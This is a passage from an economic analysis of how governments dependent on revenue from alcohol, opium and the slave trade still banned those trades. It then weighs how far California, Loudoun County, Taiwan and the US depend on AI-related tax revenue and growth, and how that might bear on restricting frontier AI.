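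Earlier votes suggest that the income tax removed an obstacle to Prohibition but did not create the demand for it. In December 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 for a Prohibition amendment, short of the two-thirds it needed. Some members may have been more willing to vote yes because they expected the amendment to fail. But the elections of November 1916 brought in many more supporters of a ban, when income taxes supplied only about 16 percent of federal revenue. The war also helped the campaign, since many brewers were German-American and brewing used up grain. Some temperance leaders had supported the income tax because they foresaw that the loss of liquor revenue would be an obstacle to a ban.

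Prohibition took effect in January 1920 and lasted less than fourteen years. After adjusting for prices, Boudreaux and Pritchard find that income tax receipts fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1933, and total federal receipts were down 42 percent by 1932. The Democratic platform that year called for repeal "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue". A leader of the repeal effort in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years".

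Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that the government's need for revenue helps explain the repeal of Prohibition, which is usually attributed to the policy's failure and the public's weariness with it. Congress could have satisfied drinkers by spending nothing on enforcement, they argue, much as American states kept adultery laws but ignored them. But it could not openly tax a product that the Constitution banned, so only repeal would bring in money. They accept that public opinion had also shifted. Repeal during the Depression would also create jobs in breweries and bars, so its timing is consistent with a wish for either revenue or jobs.

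The income tax, which had replaced liquor revenue, also had opponents. Wealthy industrialists such as the du Ponts joined labour leaders in backing the repeal of Prohibition, hoping that liquor taxes would hold the income tax down. From 1934 effective income tax rates fell for taxpayers with incomes up to $20,000, but not for the du Ponts. Liquor taxes rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 percent in 1936, well below their share before Prohibition.

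### Vodka in Russia

Tsarist Russia depended on alcohol about as heavily, and its government also sold it. The state vodka monopoly supplied 28 percent of the state budget, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Russian Empire)*. *Drinking . . . We Cannot Do without It* (2006) puts the share from all alcohol at a third in the early twentieth century.

Villages across the empire had petitioned to close their local liquor shops, and Nicholas II had come to believe that temperance would cure social ills. In January 1914 he dismissed a finance minister who had defended the monopoly. In August he banned vodka sales during mobilization, and then for the rest of the war. According to 1914-1918-online, he and his advisers thought drunkenness had contributed to Russia's defeat by Japan and to the disorders of 1905. They expected a sober army to fight better, so in the terms of the earlier rule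 they thought *S*, the security lost, was negative. In a telegram dated 28 September and quoted by Time magazine, the tsar told an uncle that he had decided "to abolish forever the government sale of vodka".

Nicholas II had no other revenue ready when he banned vodka in 1914. A member of parliament, Andrei Shingarev, complained a year later that no country in history had given up its main source of income during a war. The government adopted an income tax in 1916, too late to help much, and people distilled their own untaxed spirits. *Drinking . . . We Cannot Do without It* argues that the lost revenue worsened the wartime economic crisis and helped to spark the revolution. This may overstate the ban's effect. By 1915 the war was costing roughly ten times as much a year as vodka had brought in, so the government would have had to borrow and print money even with the vodka revenue.

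The Bolsheviks kept the ban on vodka at first. Sunday Magazine's *Vodka or Ruin* quotes a senior official who told a magazine in 1922 that no intelligent Russian wanted vodka back, but that the country had to choose between two evils, vodka and economic ruin. A full state monopoly returned in August 1925, "largely for fiscal reasons", according to the reference article *Alcohol Monopoly*. In 1930 Stalin, who officially discouraged drunkenness, ordered maximum vodka output to help pay for industrialization. When Mikhail Gorbachev restricted sales again in 1985, the Soviet government lost 8 to 11 billion roubles a year, and the campaign added to his unpopularity.

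The official in 1922 still regarded vodka as a curse. Officials still expressed disapproval after state sales returned, but the government needed the revenue.

### Indian opium and the agreement with China

In Bengal, the government of British India licensed opium growers, processed the crop in two factories and auctioned the product in Calcutta to private merchants, who shipped most of it to China. It also charged a duty on opium that crossed its territory from states under Indian princes. In 1880 opium supplied 14 percent of India's principal revenue. By 1906 the share had fallen to 7 percent, John Morley, the British minister responsible for India, told the House of Commons that May (Hansard, 1906). A month earlier, he had reported that direct exports to China brought in about £3 million of the £4.05 million that opium earned in 1904–5 (Hansard, 1906).

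The motion debated in May called the opium trade "morally indefensible" and asked the government to end it quickly. Its sponsor, Theodore Taylor, suggested that India could make up the lost revenue by spending less on its army, because Japan had just severely weakened Russia, which British officials feared would invade from the north. Failing that, Britain could pay India a subsidy for two or three years. Morley sympathized with the motion but asked how he was to replace £3 million. He told members to find the savings before giving up opium, and noted that nobody cheered. He thought there was little point in discussing whether the British Treasury would provide the money. New taxes in India would make people with no vote in Parliament pay for its moral objection to opium.

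The House agreed to the motion anyway. Morley promised only that if China seriously wanted to restrict opium, Britain would not stand in the way, even at some sacrifice. That September the Chinese government announced that it would end opium smoking within ten years. Under a 1907 agreement, India would cut its exports by a tenth of their starting level each year while China cut its own poppy crop at the same rate. Britain would continue the cuts after 1910 only if China had kept its side. The matching cuts answered defenders of the trade, who had argued for years that Chinese growers would supply whatever India gave up.

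India's net opium revenue rose at first during the phase-out, from £3.7 million in 1906–7, the last year before the agreement, to £4.6 million in 1908–9, according to Hansard (1911). Edwin Montagu, a junior minister, explained that restricted supply had raised prices and reduced the government's expenses. A cigarette tax works similarly. If buyers cut their purchases by half a percent for each percent that the price rises, removing a fifth of the supply raises the price by about 56 percent and revenue by a quarter. The gain was temporary because sales had to end, but it gave India time to adjust.

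India shipped its last legal chest of opium to China in 1913. China stopped keeping its side of the bargain after the central government lost control of the country and local warlords encouraged and taxed poppy growing. India didn't resume exports to China, though it kept supplying Southeast Asia for at least another twenty years.

It is hard to tell how much morality contributed. Opium's share of revenue had halved before anyone signed an agreement, and an Indian finance official had welcomed the decline because opium income was unpredictable. According to an extract published by the Historical Association, opium profits had also moved into other channels by the end of the nineteenth century, which would have left fewer merchants to fight for the trade. For these reasons, a motion in Parliament would probably have achieved less in 1880.

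### The colonial officials who lived on opium

In Southeast Asia the dependence was much deeper. Opium supplied more than half the revenue of the Straits Settlements (Singapore, Penang and Melaka) at its nineteenth-century peak, and 55 percent in the early 1920s, according to *The Sticky Problem of Opium Revenue* (Kim, 2020). In southern Vietnam, then a French colony, it supplied about half. Kim, a political scientist, warned in an interview, *Diana Kim on the Opium Industry in Colonial Southeast Asia* (Collins, 2020), that such figures are imprecise because officials kept changing how they calculated them. She also said that the most dependent colonies reported lower shares, around 20 to 30 percent, after governments took over opium sales from private contractors.

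These takeovers of the opium trade, which began in Burma in 1894, gave colonial governments control of everything from imports to retail shops. Governments described them as steps towards prohibition, but critics called this hypocrisy because the state was now selling the drug. Diana Kim's *Empires of Vice* gives much of the credit for getting the colonies to stop to the minor officials who ran the system, while historians usually credit pressure from missionaries, doctors and foreign diplomats. The officials dealt with opium smokers as prisoners, labourers and taxpayers, and their reports gradually turned a habit that the state had tolerated into an official problem. Kim says in The Docket's *An Interview with Diana Kim about Empires of Vice* that they often did this inadvertently, and felt ambivalent about the institution they worked for.

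Singapore's officials spent years looking for other revenue. They considered taxes on kerosene, tobacco, alcohol, estates and pawnbroking, and a poll tax on Chinese migrants that would have had to reach $10 or $15 a head (all sums here are in the local dollar). A representative of the Chamber of Commerce called an income tax "fifty if not one hundred years in advance of the times" and predicted that it would drive away capital, the threat that Lindblom and Block later described.

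At a conference in Geneva in 1924–25, other countries accused Britain of delaying reform for the sake of money. London pressed the colony to act, and in August 1925 its financial adviser, Arthur Pountney, proposed saving up for the loss. The government would put $30 million into an Opium Revenue Replacement Reserve Fund and add a tenth of its revenue each year. If a fund starts with *F*, earns interest at rate *i* and receives a contribution *c* each year, its yearly income after *n* years is

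*iF*(1 + *i*)^*n* + *c*[(1 + *i*)^*n* − 1]

Pountney expected the fund, at a 4 percent return, to produce an annual income of $2.05 million after five years and $5.9 million after twenty. Those projections imply contributions of about $2.7 million a year. If the contributions were a tenth of all revenue, and opium supplied 55 percent of revenue, then opium was bringing in about $15 million a year. The fund's income after twenty years would have replaced roughly two-fifths of that amount.

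The fund was a forerunner of Norway's oil fund, although Norway wasn't planning to stop producing oil. Within ten years it held $62 million in investments from Nigeria to Canada. Kim reports that some officials in London suspected the colonies of wanting to live off the interest "like rentiers". Japan invaded before the colony had banned opium voluntarily, so it's unknown whether the fund could have carried it through a ban. In 1943 the European powers announced that they would end their opium monopolies after the war, but several colonies briefly revived them when the fighting stopped. Singapore made smoking opium punishable by prison in 1951. A year later the government refused to spend any of the fund, then $55 million, on treating addicts, and by 1959 it had absorbed the money into its general surplus.

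Kim's evidence explains how a dependent government could change course better than it explains why the change came when it did. Officials designed the replacement only after diplomatic pressure had made opium an embarrassment, and the monopolies lasted until a world war broke up the system. Her research also shows that a falling revenue share can be misleading. Between the wars, French Indochina's monopoly went bankrupt after buying too much opium, and tons of it lay unsold and rotting in a bank's basement. Officials hid the losses in the accounts, and the colony appeared to be giving up opium.

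### The price of suppressing the slave trade

Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is a test of economic dependence more than fiscal dependence. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the people transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, and West Indian sugar production was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income.

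Historians have long disputed whether Britain was giving up anything valuable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited a changing British economy. If so, the case is weak evidence about dependence, because governments can easily abandon a failing industry. In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) argued that British slavery was close to its height and that public pressure forced the government to damage its own economy. The production figures support him, and Kaufmann and Pape regard the decline theory as discredited. An article in the New York Review of Books agreed that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's case, but noted that later work by the historian David Eltis could be read as restating other parts of it.

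Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade from 1808 to 1867 cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. Their eight items add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals one item, lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the lost profits of the slave trade. Most of the total is business Britain could have had, so it depends on a guess about how trade would have grown without abolition. The direct costs to the Treasury, which were naval patrols and diplomacy, compensation to slave owners, and lost customs revenue, came to only 0.22 percent.

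Britain's rivals did not follow its example. Over the next 35 years sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. Slave traders escaped the British navy by flying other countries' flags. Suppressing the trade also worsened relations with France and led to a war scare with the United States in 1841. Britain nonetheless sent more ships, searched Brazilian vessels without permission and, in 1850, attacked slave ships in Brazil's harbours. Brazil stopped importing slaves that year, and Cuba did so in 1867.

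British abolitionists never had a majority in Parliament. Before 1807 they could count on about thirty members of the House of Commons, roughly as many as the planters and slave merchants had. Kaufmann and Pape describe what followed as a "saintly logroll", in which politicians with other aims adopt a moral minority's cause. Conservatives who worried about their legitimacy found abolition easier to concede than electoral reform, partly because most of the losses would fall overseas. After 1832 Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the movement, made up about a fifth of the electorate, more than the usual gap between the main parties. Many of them feared that God would punish England for slavery, so arguments about lost trade didn't persuade them.

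In 1850 Parliament debated withdrawing the African patrols but kept them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) cites a study by Gwee and Tan, which found that principle was the main influence on members' votes on ending the patrols. But voters would pay only so much. In 1846 Parliament equalized the duties on sugar, which let slave-grown sugar compete in British shops, and slave exports from West Africa rose.

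### When governments acted and when the bans lasted

| Case | Share of revenue or income | Replacement revenue | Rivals' conduct | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade, 1807 | West Indian sugar about 4% of national income | Little needed, since most losses were private | Took over the trade until Britain coerced them | Permanent |
| Indian opium exports to China, 1907–13 | 14% of principal revenue in 1880, 7% in 1906 | Growth in other revenue, and higher opium prices during the phase-out | China agreed to equal cuts | India stopped, but Chinese production recovered |
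| Opium in the Straits Settlements, 1925–1940s | 55% in the early 1920s | A savings fund that war overtook | Other empires faced the same pressure | Sales ended only after the Second World War |
| American alcohol, 1920 | About a third before 1914 | Income tax, until the Depression | No rival gained | Repealed in 1933 |
| Russian vodka, 1914 | 28% to a third | None ready | No rival gained, and the tsar expected a stronger army | State monopoly back by 1925 |

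A government can ban an industry it depends on for revenue. Russia gave up more than a quarter of its budget when it banned alcohol in wartime. But the money still influenced when governments acted and whether they kept their bans. Congress resisted the temperance movement for half a century while liquor taxes supplied a third of its revenue, and Singapore postponed a ban for as long as officials could find no other tax. In Russia and the United States, the return of legal alcohol followed a shortage of money. Governments therefore seem to need replacement revenue less to pass a ban than to keep one, and that revenue has to last through economic slumps.

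War played a part in nearly every case. It turned the American income tax, then only a few years old, into the government's main source of revenue, gave Nicholas a reason to ban vodka, and broke up the colonial opium monopolies. This is consistent with Block's view that investors lose much of their influence over governments in a major war. It also means that campaigners could seldom have chosen when these changes happened.

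The people who condemned a trade often didn't have to pay for ending it. Members of Parliament in London didn't have to balance India's budget, and planters in Jamaica had few votes in the Commons. American Prohibition, by contrast, took a legal pleasure from millions of voters at home, and it was the only one of these bans that voters reversed.

These cases are much weaker evidence about strategic dependence. A country that gives up alcohol gives its rivals no advantage. China's promise protected India from losing its market to Chinese growers, and Britain could safely let other countries profit from slavery because its navy had won command of the sea at Trafalgar in 1805. None of these governments believed it was giving up the means to defend itself. Cases in which states renounced weapons are a closer comparison.

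The table also cannot show how often dependent governments give up an industry, because it includes only governments that acted. Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was the most expensive moral policy they could find. A fair count would start with every government that drew, say, a tenth of its revenue from a trade under moral attack. It would include those that did nothing and those that reversed their decision, as New Zealand did on tobacco, though over a much smaller sum. Iraq and Saudi Arabia would both be on that list, and neither has given up its oil.

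## AI as a source of growth and tax revenue

No government levies an excise tax on AI, but governments collect revenue from it indirectly. They tax chipmakers' profits and investors' gains from selling shares that AI has made more valuable, and some counties tax the computers in data centers, the warehouse-like buildings where AI systems run. At the end of 2026, this revenue is large in a few places but small in most national budgets.

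### California's budget

California is home to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, and to leading AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) cites a September analysis by the fiscal office of the state Senate's Republicans. The office found that projected tax revenue for the General Fund, the state's main account, had risen by $53 billion over three years compared with the budget passed in 2025, and it pointed to AI-driven capital gains. California taxes capital gains, which are profits from selling shares or other property, like wages, at up to 13.3 percent. Many technology workers also receive part of their pay in shares, so their income tax rises with the share price.

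The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives California's legislature nonpartisan budget advice, put state revenue at $220.0 billion for 2024–25, $243.8 billion for 2025–26 and $237.8 billion for 2026–27 in its *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026). The $53 billion increase is about 7.6 percent of the three-year total of $701.6 billion. Indonesia gets roughly the same share of its revenue from cigarettes. Tobacco duty supplied twice that share of British revenue in 1950, and oil supplies nearly seven times that share of Saudi Arabia's.

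The 7.6 percent is only a rough measure of AI's contribution to California's revenue. It compares two forecasts, and the earlier one projected a decline in revenue in 2025–26, according to YubaNet, which republishes the Office's analyses. Some of the increase therefore corrects a forecast that was too low. But technology shares had been climbing since late 2022, so the earlier forecast already included some revenue from AI. Tax returns also don't separate gains on AI shares from other gains.

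A windfall turns into dependence when a government commits it to services that people expect to continue. According to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom's last budget relied largely on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health care. California had made a similar mistake during the stock market boom of 2021. The legislature put most of its surplus into one-time spending, but it still expected the lasting commitments in that year's budget to grow from $3.4 billion to $12.4 billion within a few years, according to *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Norway avoids this problem by saving its oil income and spending only the expected return.

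In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the Office calls the present boom an apparent speculative bubble. Its main forecast, which already allows for a weaker market, has a deficit of $2 billion in 2027–28 and about $15 billion in 2028–29. If shares peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027, the 2028–29 deficit would reach $35 billion, as Yu reports. That is about 14 percent of the revenue the Office forecast in May for that year. Only $20 billion of the deficit would come from the crash, because California would be short the other $15 billion anyway.

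Earlier busts were as bad or worse. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, revenue dropped 18 percent in 2001–02, 17 percent in 2008–09 and 21 percent in 2022–23, each time soon after a boom had led the state to raise its forecasts. The 2022–23 drop came without a national recession. In May the Office thought a repeat of the dot-com bust could leave a revenue shortfall of $100 billion.

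The Office was already pessimistic in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025), however. It warned against betting that AI-fuelled exuberance would last, and tax collections then beat expectations for another year. Jason Sisney, who writes a newsletter on the state's finances, thinks the budget has in many ways never been stronger. In *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April* (2026), he calculates that if collections kept running ahead of forecast at the recent pace, revenue would beat the June projections by about $30 billion by mid-2028, compared with the $11 billion the Office expects. He says revenue could also fall billions below the Office's forecast, and both agree that the result depends mainly on share prices and the technology industry.

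### What other treasuries get

Minnesota officials expect the state to have $5.7 billion left over at the end of its 2028–29 budget period, and they credit AI-related investment for much of the improved outlook. But $5 billion of that is carried over from the current period, and Marsden reports that they expect spending to exceed revenue by $1.8 billion in the period after 2028–29. New York raised its tax forecast for the current year by $8.1 billion, mostly because of Wall Street profits, and AI is one of several contributors to those profits.

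The federal government taxes the same gains and pay, but it has many more sources of revenue. Nvidia, the biggest winner from AI, earned $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At the full federal rate of 21 percent, which is higher than the rate Nvidia actually pays, its corporate tax would be about $17 billion for the quarter and nearly $70 billion over a year, a little over 1 percent of federal revenue.

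Nvidia's customers reduce their own taxes by buying its chips, because since 2025 federal law has let companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 on chips and Nvidia makes $65 of profit on the sale. The government collects less than $14 from Nvidia, while the customer's tax bill falls by $21. The government gets the difference back in later years, when the customer has no deductions left for the chips, but only if the chips earn a taxable profit. While the building boom lasts, AI therefore brings in much less corporate tax than would normally be expected from the industry's profits.

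The US government also takes a direct cut of some chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of certain sales in exchange for permission to make them. The government now takes 25 percent through a tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that since 15 January 2026 the duty has applied to a narrow set of advanced chips that enter the United States but aren't meant for use there. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the duty is charged when they pass through the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips take this route. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, thinks the duty was a condition for letting a major American company keep selling to China.

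Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's China chip sales directly with President Trump. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that he had offered 15, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). When the 15 percent deal became public in 2025, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that the government was gambling with national security to raise revenue.

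If that was the gamble, it has raised little money. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). A duty of a quarter of that would come to $600 million, though customs officers charge it on the declared import value, which may differ from the sale price. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and Beijing has been holding back imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

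The government had approved the sale of far more chips than Nvidia and AMD sold. By May it had licensed 879,868 for sale to companies with Chinese ties, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. If all of them had sold for about $27,000 each, roughly what Chinese buyers were paying early in the year, the duty would have come to less than $6 billion, or about a tenth of a percent of federal revenue. A government may still be reluctant to restrict the trade, but for some reason other than this revenue.

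Taiwan's national budget depends more on AI than the US federal budget does. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, reported about NT$230 billion of income tax for 2024, equal to about 6 percent of all taxes collected in Taiwan that year. AI accounted for only part of TSMC's business in 2024 but has become more important to the company since. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8 percent in 2025, largely through exports of chips and servers, and the legislature used part of a tax surplus to give every resident NT$10,000. Because Taiwan makes the hardware rather than the AI systems, a campaign against frontier AI in other countries could reduce its tax revenue even if no Taiwanese voters joined.

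### Counties that live off data centers

Local governments depend most heavily on AI-related revenue. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that they provided 31 percent of the county's local revenue. Many of these buildings predate the AI boom and host ordinary websites and business software, so the county depends more on computing in general than on frontier AI.

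Most of the money comes from a yearly tax on the computers. Loudoun values a server at half its purchase price in the first year, then at 40, 30, 20 and finally 10 percent, and charges $4.15 for each $100 of value. A million dollars' worth of new servers brings in $20,750 in the first year but only $4,150 in the fifth. The county therefore needs its data centers to keep replacing equipment to sustain this revenue. If operators had bought the same amount in each of the past five years and then stopped, revenue from the tax would be down 27 percent after one year and 47 percent after two, even if every data center kept running.

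Loudoun has used the money to cut its property tax rate by more than a third since the early 2010s, so homeowners would notice if it disappeared. They would notice the lost jobs less, since a typical data center employs only about 50 people once it is built, according to the auditors.

In July 2026, Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centers use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Marsden reports that up to $600 million a year can go to the state's General Fund, about 2 percent of that fund's revenue, and that anything above this goes into a fund for refunds to the operators. The tax reaches this cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Beyond that, the state gains nothing more from the tax when another data center opens, so the cap limits how dependent the state can become on this revenue.

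The table compares these shares with those of tobacco and oil. The AI figures measure different things, from one company's tax to a change in a forecast, so only the large differences mean much.

| Government | Source of money | Share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 52% | January–September 2026 |
| Loudoun County | Data centers | 31% of local revenue | Reported in 2024 |
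| Britain | Tobacco duty | about 15% | 1950 |
| California | Increase in tax forecasts, largely from AI | 7.6% of the General Fund | 2024–25 to 2026–27 |
| Indonesia | Cigarette excise | 7–8% | 2023 |
| Taiwan | TSMC's income tax | about 6% of taxes | 2024 |
| Virginia | Electricity tax on data centers, at its limit | about 2% of the General Fund | From July 2026 |
| United States | Nvidia's corporate tax, if paid at the full rate | a little over 1% | Latest quarter, times four |
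| United States | Duty on chips bound for China | under 0.05% | Latest quarter, times four |

Counties and states rely on this money most. The federal government would decide whether to ban or pause frontier AI nationally, and the revenue is a much weaker reason for it to refuse. However, Californians hold 52 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, and members of Congress are likely to care about their own state's budget.

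### How much growth comes from AI

National governments talk about growth much more than about tax. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated AI's contribution to American growth by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, or 2.5 percent of GDP, which was about 1.3 percentage points above the earlier trend.

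Furman assumes that 75 percent of that extra money paid for imports, which add nothing to American GDP, and finds that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Rising share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend. With this effect included, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. In the model, the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates in response to the boom, which holds back other kinds of investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers did fall, from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP.

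Furman stresses that this is one model and that other methods should be tried. He also leaves out any gain from AI making workers more productive, which he considers "debatable and not large" so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found only small effects on productivity. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so there is plenty of room for larger gains later.

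Other figures make the country look much more dependent. Furman himself calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of that year. Journalists and politicians widely repeated the number, which counts the spending without subtracting imports. The headline of Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* suggests that the United States could "be in a recession" without data centers. In the model that Furman used, if the building boom ended and the gains in AI stocks vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be well short of a recession, though Furman also asks whether the model's prediction is correct.

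The boom may also get bigger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned data centers would require investment averaging 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than canals, railways or electrification did. If three-quarters of the money still went abroad, American producers would receive about 0.9 percent of GDP. Losing that much business would hurt, but many governments have accepted losses of that size. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's annual loss from suppressing the slave trade was twice as large.

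Governments expect far more from AI than it has delivered so far. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, though it gives no forecast for GDP. When Britain announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, and valued the gains at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. If productivity grew that much faster for ten years, the British economy would be about 16 percent larger than otherwise.

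China's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 sets targets for AI use instead of income. Adoption of AI devices and agents is meant to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, when AI is supposed to be a major source of growth. China charges qualifying technology companies 15 percent corporate tax instead of the usual 25, so for now it is giving up revenue to get that growth.

Under the earlier rule, officials act on *G*, the growth they expect to lose, so the numbers in these plans matter more than Furman's. A minister who believes AI will make the economy 16 percent larger will protect the industry much more firmly than one who has seen a gain of 0.6 percent. The first belief is also harder to disprove, because the growth is always expected a few years from now.

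But how much growth a restriction on AI would sacrifice depends on the restriction. A ban on training more capable systems would still let companies use existing ones, and because AI use was still light in mid-2026, much of the benefit of those systems had yet to arrive. Such a ban would sacrifice only the growth that future systems would have added. Officials and companies therefore overstate the cost of restricting frontier AI when they quote the whole expected gain from AI.

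### Revenue that rests on expected profits

A treasury collects cigarette duty on packs that people buy this year, so the revenue continues if smokers feel ashamed but keep smoking. California's revenue from AI depends instead on share prices, which reflect the profits that investors expect over many years. A campaign that changed those expectations could reduce the state's revenue even without a vote in any legislature or a fall in any AI company's sales.

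A standard formula for valuing shares makes this clearer. Let *D* be the profit paid out to shareholders next year, *g* the rate at which it grows, and *r* the yearly return that investors require. Now add *h*, the chance each year that the government shuts the business down and leaves the shares worthless. The price is then approximately

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g* + *h*)

Suppose investors require an 8 percent annual return and expect profits to grow by 5 percent a year. With no risk of closure, the shares are worth 33 times next year's payout (1 ÷ 0.03). If investors come to expect a 1 percent chance of closure each year, the shares are worth 25 times the payout (1 ÷ 0.04), a quarter less. For a company with no growth, like a cigarette maker in a shrinking market, the same risk reduces the price by only 11 percent, from 12.5 to 11.1 times the payout. Fast-growing companies lose more because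 more of their value comes from distant years, which they are less likely to reach.

When a share price falls, the tax on gains falls by a larger percentage. An investor who bought a share at $60 and sells it at $100 owes tax on $40. If the price drops by a quarter, to $75, the taxable gain is only $15, and the tax on it at California's top rate falls by more than 60 percent, from $5.32 to $2.00. The investor may also decide not to sell, in which case no tax is due yet. Income tax on shares paid as wages falls by the same percentage as the price.

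This could make governments more hostile to an AI campaign than they were to anti-smoking campaigns at the same stage. A finance minister in 1965 could let doctors denounce cigarettes and worry about the duty later, but a governor whose budget relies on taxes on share gains has a reason to defend the AI industry's reputation as soon as investors start to take its critics seriously. If the campaign lowers share prices anyway, the government loses that revenue before any law passes, so it depends less on the industry and the law costs the treasury less.

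The effect of stigma on share prices is uncertain. Blondeel and colleagues found no systematic evidence that divestment had raised the fossil fuel industry's cost of capital. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), the economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had returned about 3 percent a year more than comparable shares, which suggests that disapproval had kept their prices low. Later work by David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for how profitable these companies were and how little they invested. Public disapproval may therefore have little effect by itself. In the formula, it matters when investors expect it to reduce sales or lead to a law.

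AI companies may be more exposed to stigma than cigarette makers or oil companies because they depend on outside financing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than the cash their operations bring in. They are turning to loans, leases and joint ventures to pay for the rest. A company that finances itself from its profits can ignore a pension fund that sells its shares, but one that has to borrow every year for a new data center needs lenders to believe in the business for decades.

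Huang resigned in November 2026 amid allegations about his personal conduct, and between 13 and 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 9 percent. It had regained about half of the loss by the 24th, according to Sisney. KQED's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) linked the slide in Nvidia's shares to the risk to the state's budget. In the same week, however, the US government blocked China's remote access to Nvidia's newest chips and Nvidia reported that it had stopped shipping older chips there, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the scandal. The allegations were also about one executive rather than about AI.

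### What a crash would change

Share prices could also collapse for reasons unrelated to stigma, such as disappointing profits or too many data centers. California would then lose the revenue whether or not it restricted AI. In the earlier rule, *R* includes only the revenue that a restriction would destroy, so it excludes revenue already lost in a crash. If the crash came between 2026 and 2028, the legislature would have less revenue to lose by passing the same law in 2028 than in 2026.

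Legislators might not feel less dependent on AI after a crash. California's revenue recovered after each of its earlier busts, and technology companies led much of the recovery, so officials would have some reason to wait for the next boom instead of passing rules that could prevent it. Governments that are short of money also become less willing to give up the revenue they still have. The United States legalized alcohol again during the Depression partly because the treasury needed the tax, and New Zealand's new government dropped the country's smoking law when it needed to pay for tax cuts. A crash would therefore weaken dependence on AI most where officials had stopped expecting the money to return.

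Debt from the data center building boom could also give finance ministries a stake in the industry's survival, even if AI companies stopped paying much tax. If data centers failed to earn enough to repay their loans, the banks, insurers and funds that lent the money would share the losses, and governments might have to decide whether to rescue some of those lenders.

### States that taxed or regulated the industry anyway

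States probably fear losing investment most with data centers, since a company can build in a neighboring state instead. For years, that fear led states to compete by offering tax breaks. Marsden reports that Wisconsin, which has attracted a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, may give up $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028.

Several states have now cut tax breaks for data centers or moved to limit them. Maine and Nebraska have repealed theirs. Minnesota and North Carolina have ended sales tax exemptions on the electricity data centers use, and North Carolina expects $21.4 million from the change in its first full year. Washington has ended its exemptions for replacement servers and some refurbishments. Arizona, Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have moved to pause or restrict new breaks, and New Jersey has halved a planned $500 million program.

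These decisions are good evidence that states can bargain with data center companies, but weaker evidence that states would turn against AI. Ending a tax break raises money if most companies stay, just as a higher cigarette tax does if most smokers keep buying, so a state can support it purely out of self-interest. Local opposition to data centers makes it easier to end the tax breaks, though many residents object more to noise and electricity bills than to what the computers do.

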